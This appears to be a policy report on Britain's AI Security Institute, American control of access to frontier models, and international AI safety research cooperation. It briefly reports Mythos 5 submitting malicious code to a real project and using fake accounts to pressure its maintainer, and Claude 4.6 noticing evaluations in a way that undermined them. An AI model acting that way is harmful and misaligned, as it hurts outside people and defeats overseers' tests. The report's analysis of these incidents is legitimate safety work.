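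But a developer in a hurry, or one with something to hide, can refuse access, and these are the cases where a regulator would matter. Other governments can also interfere. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, and its access resumed only after 17 days. AISI might also hesitate to embarrass companies whose consent it needs, although the November letter's blunt view of current safety techniques suggests that it is willing to criticise the industry as a whole.

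Others ask what AISI adds when American evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI models can complete, do similar work. One answer is that AISI is part of a government. Under Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, it was likely to move closer to the intelligence agencies, which know things about attackers that a non-profit does not. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI could act as an honest broker between the two AI superpowers because it belongs to neither. That seems optimistic, given how close Britain is to the United States, but a third country may find a British institute easier to trust than an American one.

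Irving makes a different case for having several evaluators. When he left DeepMind, he assumed he was giving up technical safety research for policy work, because he thought the important research needed a developer's resources. He now thinks he was wrong. He argues that safety teams inside the companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, and that independent groups can try others. If he is right, some overlap between AISI and METR is a minor drawback.

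Few people can do this work, and AISI, METR and the developers all recruit from among them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn it against spreading them too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder. AISI already funds outside alignment research through its Alignment Project. In October 2026 it was inviting expressions of interest from research directors, the kind of person it had just lost when Irving left. He describes the remaining staff as a deep bench of talented people and is still trying to recruit others for the institute.

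### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers gave other evaluators access that goes beyond testing before release. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

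OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These agreements have the same basic weakness as AISI's, because the developer grants the access and can restrict it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that questioned the developers in October, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what one evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

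Even so, the new arrangements could make AISI less important to the developers. An outside tester sees a nearly finished model for a limited time, while somebody with an employee's access can watch how the company trains it, how staff use it internally and what goes wrong. The risk described in the institute's own letter would first appear during this internal work, because a company that uses AI to build its next model does so long before it sends that model to AISI for testing. An organisation that embeds evaluators in the companies may also be a more attractive employer for the few people who can do this work.

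The institute could ask for the same access, and Burnham's third principle would support the request. It would need enough experienced staff to send to California, where they would work close to companies that can pay them much more. Britain also has another route through Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account, Apollo is one of the organisations that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, so the British public money spent since 2023 may have helped to produce it.

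## When the White House asked developers to hold models back from British testers

Britain negotiated its early access to frontier models with the companies that build them, and those agreements do not bind the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A newspaper reported 17 days later that the administration had changed its mind.

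### How Washington took charge of access

Until the summer, the institute was among the first to get new models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April the institute was the only non-American government body to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit new models for testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the period had reportedly been 90 days until lobbyists intervened. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that American officials see a model before any "trusted partner" does, and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. The process was voluntary, but it put Britain behind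 the United States in access to new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department banned foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even by foreigners working for American companies, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. On 26 June, Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies, and on 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, but lost that access within days of Anthropic offering it.

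OpenAI ran into similar trouble that month when the administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, although company executives said the voluntary process in Trump's order did not exist yet (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company had told the government it did not want to release models this way in the long run (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

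In July an administration official insisted that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 4 August officials met technology executives to finalise the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process covers only models whose developers keep them under tight control, and that nobody knew how the government would enforce it. The government kept the rules private, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says they reportedly require companies to hold a submitted model in a high-security environment for 30 days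 and log all access to it.

By the end of August, the companies faced an unpublished, officially voluntary procedure run by a government that had recently made one of them switch off its best products. A request from that government was likely to carry more weight than a memorandum with Britain.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request

On 1 September Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, went only to vetted users. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Citing the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing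 a model.

The institute lost a lot by missing this model. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model's two forms, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, had the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before release, but it examined the model's ability to do AI research and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. AISI could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 after release, as any customer could. But Fable 5.1's safeguards block many of the hacking and biology tasks that the institute most wants to measure, so a poor score could reflect either weak abilities or effective safeguards.

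By contrast, according to Jones, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release, which was also the week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

Politico first reported the White House request on 24 September. According to the summary in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

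Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched two days before his story appeared. By his count, Opus 5.5 was the second model Anthropic had declined to submit that month. Neither company replied to him.

The British government said little in public. In early September the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the missing model in the Commons, and the prime minister acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Stan notes that after Politico's report, de Zoete acknowledged that the institute had no access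 to Anthropic's model.

Much of this story depends on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| The institute did not have Mythos 5.1 | The Financial Times, and later de Zoete |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review | A person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg; none of them named |
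| The aim was to secure American systems first | The same senior US official |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Press reports that the request covered them; OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph; the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Reuters no immediate comment |

The request is fairly well established, because officials from both governments described it to different outlets. It is much less certain what OpenAI did with its September models.

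The 17 days are the gap between two newspaper reports, not the length of the interruption. Anthropic was already withholding a model on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and it would normally have shared that model some time before release. The date of the request is not public. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would put the request in August or earlier. That makes it odd that OpenAI gave the institute Astra, but OpenAI may have received its request later, or American officials may have finished with Astra before the British started.

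### Was the reason a good one?

A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever has it first, whether they want to repair the flaws or exploit them. If American officials get a few weeks to patch government systems before anybody else sees the model, fewer people can leak it or misuse it in the meantime. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay.

British testing also carries some risk. In July, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) calls this a serious incident, though it caused no real-world harm, and says the institute has since tightened its security. American officials may well have had this in mind, but the senior official gave Politico a different reason.

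The claim that the policy has been consistent is weaker. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had examined both Mythos and Fable before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and the institute tested Astra in September. The official's statement fits these facts only if the policy had always been for the Americans to test first and the British soon afterwards. In that case something changed with Mythos 5.1, which the institute was still waiting for more than three weeks after its release.

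Chatham House had already criticised such limits in July. It argued that shutting out allied safety institutes does not prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI, such as a global financial crash, and weakens the evidence and trust governments would need to handle one. This argument seems right for a long exclusion but is less persuasive against a delay of a week or two.

### What Britain could withhold

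Britain had very little leverage in this dispute. Its institute could have stopped supplying useful findings to developers and the American government, but that would have left the British government less well informed too. The United States has its own testing centre, CAISI, and private evaluators such as METR. Losing the British tests would have hurt the United States, but probably not enough to force a change of policy.

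The American government, by contrast, could threaten to withhold permission to sell abroad, which every developer needs. It had used that power in June. A peer complained in the Lords debate that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

This exposes a weakness in influence by adoption that the earlier examples did not. A government can overrule its own developers, even one that finds a foreign tester useful and has been willing to work with it for years, as Anthropic had.

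### Why the White House changed its mind

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration would again allow developers to give the institute models before release. There are at least four plausible reasons.

British lobbying is the only explanation with direct support. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph and Guardian coverage, credits behind-the-scenes work by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The story appeared the day before Narayan was due to give a speech on AI security, so people around him had a motive to credit him. Burnham and Trump had also met in New York on 22 September, but the request was apparently still in force when Politico reported it two days later, so if the prime minister raised it, he did not get an immediate answer. The lobbying explanation is more likely because the reported change concerns the British institute in particular, whereas a general change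 of policy would presumably have covered other allied institutes as well.

The developers had reasons to push for access too. Anthropic had said it wanted to widen access quickly, and Altman had objected to restrictions in June. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to American models would undercut the president's own strategy (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Lobbying had probably already shortened the review period in Trump's order from 90 days to 30. But most of these arguments were about selling models. A delay to British testing doesn't lose a developer any customers, so the companies had less reason to fight the September request than the June ban. Both companies declined to discuss the request with reporters.

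Reuters, in a story published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described the decision as part of a wider shift towards a softer stance on international safety work. It also noted that on 9 October Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The two are only loosely connected, though the timing is suggestive. The reporting rule increases Washington's own oversight of American companies, and a government could easily adopt it while keeping foreigners out. Butcher thinks that the two governments remain plainly divided over how tightly to regulate AI.

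The fourth explanation is that the request had served its purpose. Officials had asked for time to review new models, and by 11 October the models launched on 22 September had been on sale for nearly three weeks. The administration often imposes restrictions and soon lifts them, as it did with the June ban on foreign users, which lasted 18 days. It might have lifted this one even if Narayan had never called anyone.

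These causes could have worked together, and Narayan's lobbying may have determined the timing of something that was likely to happen anyway. The case for the lobbying rests on one report with an obvious beneficiary, so it would be unwise to put the chance that it was decisive much above 50%. There is no evidence that Britain threatened to withhold anything. If British diplomacy worked, it worked by persuasion, so the episode is weak evidence that the institute gives Britain leverage.

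### Is access complete again?

According to Butcher, the Telegraph's report covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google's inclusion is puzzling because the published request was addressed only to Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to Reuters, developers can now share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration. They may still choose not to, and the American head start may continue. If the United States still reviews a model first and takes 20 days of a 30-day window before release, British testers would have at most ten days. If they found a dangerous jailbreak, the developer might have little time to fix it.

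Public evidence of what has happened since is thin. On 23 October the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July, and Anthropic carried out its own analysis of the same incident, so the two were clearly still cooperating. But Mythos 5 came out before the interruption, so the models that matter are the later ones, above all Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were both available by mid-November. A dated statement that the institute had tested them before release, and for how long, would show whether the old arrangement is back. Until then, it is reasonable to describe the policy as "restored", but whether testing has returned to what it was is a guess.

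### A legal right to test

One remedy is for Parliament to give a British body the right to examine frontier models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the danger was hypothetical when Labour made the promise and that Burnham should now keep it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* favours a narrow bill that would leave technical details, including the terms of access to models, to be decided later.

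The government has not gone that far. Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, report AI-related breaches, but the amendment would not require developers to give anyone access to their models. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a separate bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

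The effect of an access law would depend heavily on its wording. The simplest version, requiring companies to submit models before releasing them in Britain, would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not release it there. To reach such a model, Parliament would have to impose the duty on any company that does business in Britain, including for models it does not sell there. Anthropic might then have had to choose between a British law and a request from its own government, and the June ban suggests it would obey its own government. The EU already legally requires developers to have models evaluated, yet it had to negotiate for access to Mythos and then lost that access because of an American directive.

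A developer could also delay a model in Britain or not release it there at all. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days apart. If British testing began only after the American review and delayed each British launch by 30 days, British users would spend more than a third of the time a version behind. Those users would include people defending British banks and hospitals against attackers who had the new version. Companies would probably accept some delay to reach a large market, but Parliament cannot know how much until it has passed the law.

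The burden would probably fall most heavily on Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London and could not easily avoid British law. A strict rule might therefore encourage the company to move work to California, contrary to the aim of British talent policy.

The Tony Blair Institute also warns against turning AISI into a regulator, because developers might then stop trusting it as an independent technical body. Parliament could instead give the legal power to a different organisation and let AISI advise that regulator. This would partly protect AISI's reputation, though companies would soon learn that whatever they showed the testers could reach the regulator.

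### An agreement with Washington, or work that needs no permission

A formal agreement with the United States would deal directly with the government that caused the interruption. It might let British testers work alongside CAISI from the start, or guarantee them a fixed number of days to test models before release. Such an agreement is possible, since the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals to multilateral ones, according to Chatham House, and there were attempts at the G7 to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners".

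Britain would have to offer something in return. American negotiators would probably ask for tighter security after the July incident, and perhaps for a say over what the institute publishes. The second condition would be a large concession, since published results are most of what other countries get from AISI. Burnham might also find it harder to press for common international standards while relying on Trump's goodwill for access. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's G20 plans need both the US and China on board, and a privileged arrangement with one of them could make the other more suspicious.

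Britain also could not rely on the agreement lasting. The administration changed its rules for Mythos 5 three times in June alone. A written promise would make a sudden reversal more embarrassing, and officials would have to explain it, but Britain could not enforce the promise.

The remaining option is to specialise in work that needs nobody's permission. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton proposes that Britain develop ways to check whether states and companies are keeping to AI agreements, which he hopes would bring economic growth and international leverage. The institute already does other work of this kind, such as testing open-weight models and improving Inspect, and Washington could not easily interrupt any of it.

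The institute would lose early access to dangerous models, which is part of what attracts its staff. Without that access, it could still have measured how far open models trail closed ones, because it uses released models for that. But it would have found the universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only after release, when criminals could have been looking for them too.

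## Joint safety research: the Singapore Consensus, the institutes' network and the Alignment Project

The White House could interrupt British testing because that testing depends on American models, but nobody needs American permission to set research priorities, compare testing methods or pay university researchers. Since late 2024, middle powers have done all of this together, through a research agenda written in Singapore, a network of government testing institutes and a British-led fund called the Alignment Project. Few could afford much of this alone, and they hope developers will find joint results harder to ignore.

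### How Singapore got a text that Americans and Chinese could accept

On 26 April 2025 Singapore's government gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Staff from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes also took part, but the contributor list includes nobody from the American institute.

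The meeting came two months after a global AI summit in Paris that many safety researchers thought had gone badly. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the Consensus, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

Eight scholars planned the Singapore Consensus: three from American universities, two from Tsinghua, two from Mila in Montreal and one from Singapore. Their draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas already published by AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Everyone at the conference received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments to keep the points that most participants agreed on. The published account mentions no vote. Contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI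 researcher's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything.

The organisers made agreement easier by limiting the text to technical research, not policy. They also did not try to settle how dangerous AI is. The Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that expert opinion on the risk of people losing control of advanced AI varies greatly, then lists research that would be useful to both sides.

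It sorts this research into three areas:

- Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. In an uplift study, for example, some people attempt a task such as a cyberattack with a model's help and others attempt it without. The difference between the groups is what the model adds.
- Development means building systems that behave as intended. To check whether a safety method works, researchers can deliberately train a model with a hidden fault, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and see whether the method finds it.
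- Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when necessary. Yoshua Bengio proposes an AI that takes no actions of its own but estimates whether another system's next step would break the safety rules, and blocks the step if so.

The Consensus also identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors lose little by sharing. It compares these competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information.

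### Did funders or developers follow it?

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped run the meeting, call the Consensus a "living document" and a roadmap for governments and developers. The officials name no funder or developer that had adopted it.

It would be hard to show that a company changed its plans because of the Singapore Consensus. The drafters started from the companies' own agendas, so if OpenAI now studies a topic on the list, it may well have been studying it before April 2025. The same is true of AISI, whose Alignment Project opened a few months later and covers some of the same topics.

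Repeat participation is a better sign. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a second meeting in May 2026, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The big American developers took part again. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came mostly from universities and research institutes, but this time employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group joined them. These companies build models, so their presence makes it a little more likely that somebody will use the text.

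The lead writers, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, added a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents had kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them. A companion report on AI agents draws on developers' accounts of their own practice and sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. So far, developers' influence on the Consensus is easier to see than any influence it has had on them.

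The 2026 edition also gives a reason to doubt that a better list of research questions would change much, since a research agenda does little to influence a company that already knows what to do and hasn't done it. It says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It describes the science on sexual abuse images of children as fairly mature and attributes the remaining problem to standards, adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove.

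### What the institutes learned from testing together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China is not a member, so the network has less reach than the Singapore meetings, but its members can run tests as well as discuss them.

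The first joint test took place just before that meeting. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. Meta had released the model openly, so the institutes didn't need permission to test it. The tests were easy, and the aim was to find out whether three competent teams would get the same answer.

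They did not, at least at first.

| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

(An F1 score drops when a model gives wrong answers and also when it misses right ones.)

On the maths problems, the teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. The gap between their results came from differences in how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model write. After the correction, the model's measured error rate in Singapore fell from about 10% to under 4%.

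The reading test scores differed because of the teams' instructions, not a bug. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic ones. If a government had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed the American team's test and failed the other two. The error would be worse in a test for a dangerous ability, because the team that tried least hard would get the lowest score and make the model look safest.

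The second exercise tested safeguards in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers examined whether the safeguards worked, how good the models' refusals were and how well the evaluators performed. Some of the evaluators were AI models, which testers use because people cannot read thousands of answers in nine languages. An AI judge that is weak in Telugu might mark a harmful answer as a refusal.

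In the third exercise the institutes moved on to AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the changes since the second exercise. The testers translated the judges' instructions into each task's language to see what difference this made, used two judge models instead of one, and asked human annotators to record more about the quality of each answer. People and machines translated English tasks into eight other languages, and native speakers checked the results. Singapore ran the tests with its own software, Moonshot, and France and South Korea also ran variations.

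This work was useful, and no single institute could have done it as well, since few governments employ testers for both Kiswahili and Korean. It led to the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, get the best performance out of a model, keep logs and find bugs. The three teams had run into nearly all of these issues with Llama in 2024, so the lessons took about twenty months to become common advice.

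The guidance should make different institutes' results easier to compare, which would matter a great deal if governments ever agreed on limits for dangerous abilities. It does not give institutes access to developers' unreleased models.

### The network drops the word "safety"

The American institute helped to lead the first exercise but is not on the list of participants in the second. The Australian account of the second exercise came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. Much of the work must have happened before his inauguration, so the new administration cannot fully explain the American institute's absence. In June 2025 the administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after Britain renamed its own.

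In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change was probably also meant to keep the United States involved. The Trump administration supports measurement, and the network's 2026 guidance complements an existing document from the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presents good evaluators mainly as a help to businesses and governments that want to adopt AI.

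The compromise kept the United States as a member but gave the other members no visible say over American decisions. Britain was the network's coordinator when the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI in September 2026. Accounts of how Britain regained access attribute it to a British minister or to American motives, not to the network.

Some members have since looked for other partners. On 28 October 2026, Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong pointed out that what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. He made this point even though Singapore's institute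 had been testing models with its partners for two years.

Twelve days later, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. It mentions the network as one body that could make results easier to compare. Google and the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean governments were not among the first signatories, though the declaration is still open. If developers publish comparable test results in the repository, that would be a change in their conduct that outsiders could check.

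Norway, which is outside the network, has also made an arrangement with Britain. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations, AISI and its Norwegian counterpart plan to share testing practice and what they know about the risks of advanced models.

### What the institutes have to spend

Published figures on the institutes are patchy. Most come from launch announcements, and some institutes have probably grown since, so the table is only a rough guide.

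| Institute | Money or staff |
|---|---|
| UK | £240 million over four years from April 2026; just over 100 technical staff |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |
| Singapore | S$50 million, announced in 2022 for the university centre that became the institute |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in late 2025 |
| Japan | About 30 staff in 2025 |
| South Korea | About 30 staff planned at its launch in late 2024 |
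| France | No separate legal body; existing state agencies and research institutes share the work |

Britain's yearly budget for its institute is roughly ten times what Canada announced for its own. This helps explain why Britain coordinates the network and why other countries use its software in their tests. Singapore has more influence than its budget would suggest because it led or helped lead all three joint exercises and hosts the Consensus meetings.

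The smaller institutes seem well aware of the problem. France's contribution to the network's recent publications is a paper on what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited. It recommends first deciding which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something. A small institute that followed this advice would probably do better to pick one subject, such as safeguards in its own languages, than to copy AISI with a tenth of the money.

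### The Alignment Project

Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund outside alignment research. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* puts typical grants at between £50,000 and £1 million. Its first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences and two British research funders. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and several philanthropic and investment funds joined later.

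The Alignment Project's partners have raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. GovCon Exec reports that the projects span eight countries and that a second round was due to open in the summer.

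It is unclear how much of the money has been awarded. The institute's announcement gives £27 million as the total available, but the project's page lists more than £27 million as already awarded to over 60 projects in the first round. If the page is right, the average grant is about £450,000.

Grantees can also share up to £5 million in cloud credits, DIGIT reports, or about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects if split equally. That would pay for many experiments on small or open models but is far too little to train a frontier model. The limit matters less for mathematical work on alignment than for studying faults that appear only in the largest models.

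Only about one in thirteen applicants was funded, so far more people are willing to do this research than the funding can support. Around 40 shortlisted applicants did not get one of the first 60 grants. AISI could follow them as a comparison group, which most talent programmes lack.

The grants are less than ten months old, so it is too early to expect many results. The most encouraging sign so far is that two frontier developers are paying for some of the work, which gives them at least some reason to read what comes out of it. However, companies may prefer research that does not interfere with their releases. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money, which is probably too little to set the agenda but enough that its departure would hurt the project.

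### Canada's share

Canada joined the Alignment Project through CIFAR, which also runs the AI chairs. In February 2026, CIFAR committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects within the initiative, each worth up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If all four received the maximum, the money would last about a year and a half. The grants are part of a research programme that CIFAR runs for Canada's AI safety institute.

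Two of the four went to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who are fellows of Amii in Edmonton and hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, according to Amii (2026). This links Canada's talent programme directly to frontier safety research at low cost. Adding up to C$165,000 a year to a chair commits its holder to a particular safety problem, and probably produces more safety research than spending the same sum on new chairs.

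Canadian money went to Canadian researchers, so the arrangement is less international than it sounds. Canada could have funded the same four people without Britain, but it would have had to run its own competition.

### How small the total is

The Alignment Project's entire fund is a little over $36 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, and at that rate it would spend the equivalent of the fund in six and a half hours. Adding the multi-year budgets announced for the British, Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes brings the total to about $450 million, which OpenAI would spend in a little over three days.

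The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of OpenAI's computing serves its customers and a good idea about alignment may need very little computing. OpenAI's spending on safety research would be a better comparison, but the company does not publish a figure. Even so, the middle powers seem unlikely to win an argument with a developer by outspending it. Their best chance is to find something the developer's own staff have missed, which is roughly Geoffrey Irving's case for independent safety research.

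### What open research can and cannot do

Open research reaches developers easily because it is free. If a professor in Edmonton publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, an engineer in San Francisco can try it the same week without asking permission. Charging for the method or limiting it to friendly companies would slow its spread, and a safety method does the most good when every developer uses it.

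But for the same reason, open research gives the countries that paid for it no leverage. The Consensus almost makes this a rule, since its areas of mutual interest are the ones where competitors lose very little by sharing. Open research also weakens each government's reason to contribute, because Japan or the Netherlands would benefit from the Alignment Project's findings whether or not they had paid anything.

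Some joint work need not be public. Canada's institute has argued for openness in evaluation while still allowing evaluators to withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons. This is partly for security and partly because a developer's model may end up training on published questions, which makes the test unreliable. A developer that wants a credible outside check therefore needs an evaluator with unpublished questions. This gives the evaluator a little bargaining power, though the developer can hire a different one.

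Wong's incident scheme might offer more. Businesses and governments that use frontier models see failures and near misses that developers may never hear about. If 22 countries collected these reports, developers would have good reason to want them, and the countries could decide together what to ask for in return. Wong did not suggest such a bargain, and the scheme is still only a proposal.

No developer appears to have publicly credited the Consensus, the network's joint tests or an Alignment Project grant with a change to a frontier model. The clearest case of a developer documenting its use of a middle power's tests involves none of the three. Britain's Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 for signs of misalignment. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, citing Anthropic, reports that the model commented so often on seeming to be in a test that Apollo decided the results were not reliable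 evidence either way.

Anthropic used the test and reported an awkward result, but it learned mostly that the test no longer worked. There is no sign that it changed the model in response. The finding has had more effect on the research agenda. The 2026 Consensus uses it to illustrate how models can undermine a test they recognise, and lists evaluations that still work on such models among its most pressing priorities.

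## Dutch chip machines, Korean memory and verification hardware

The Dutch government can block sales of chipmaking machines, whereas a government that funds open safety research cannot control who uses it. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI processors need. Chatham House lists this kind of specialisation among several strategies open to middle powers, and calls ASML's position a "geopolitical bargaining chip". Dutch governments have restricted ASML's sales repeatedly since 2019, usually after pressure from Washington. Their published reasons concern national security and the military uses of chips, not how safely AI models are built.

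### Why only one company sells the machines

A chip factory builds up layers of circuitry on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, which fit more computing power into the same area. The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because they focus the light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

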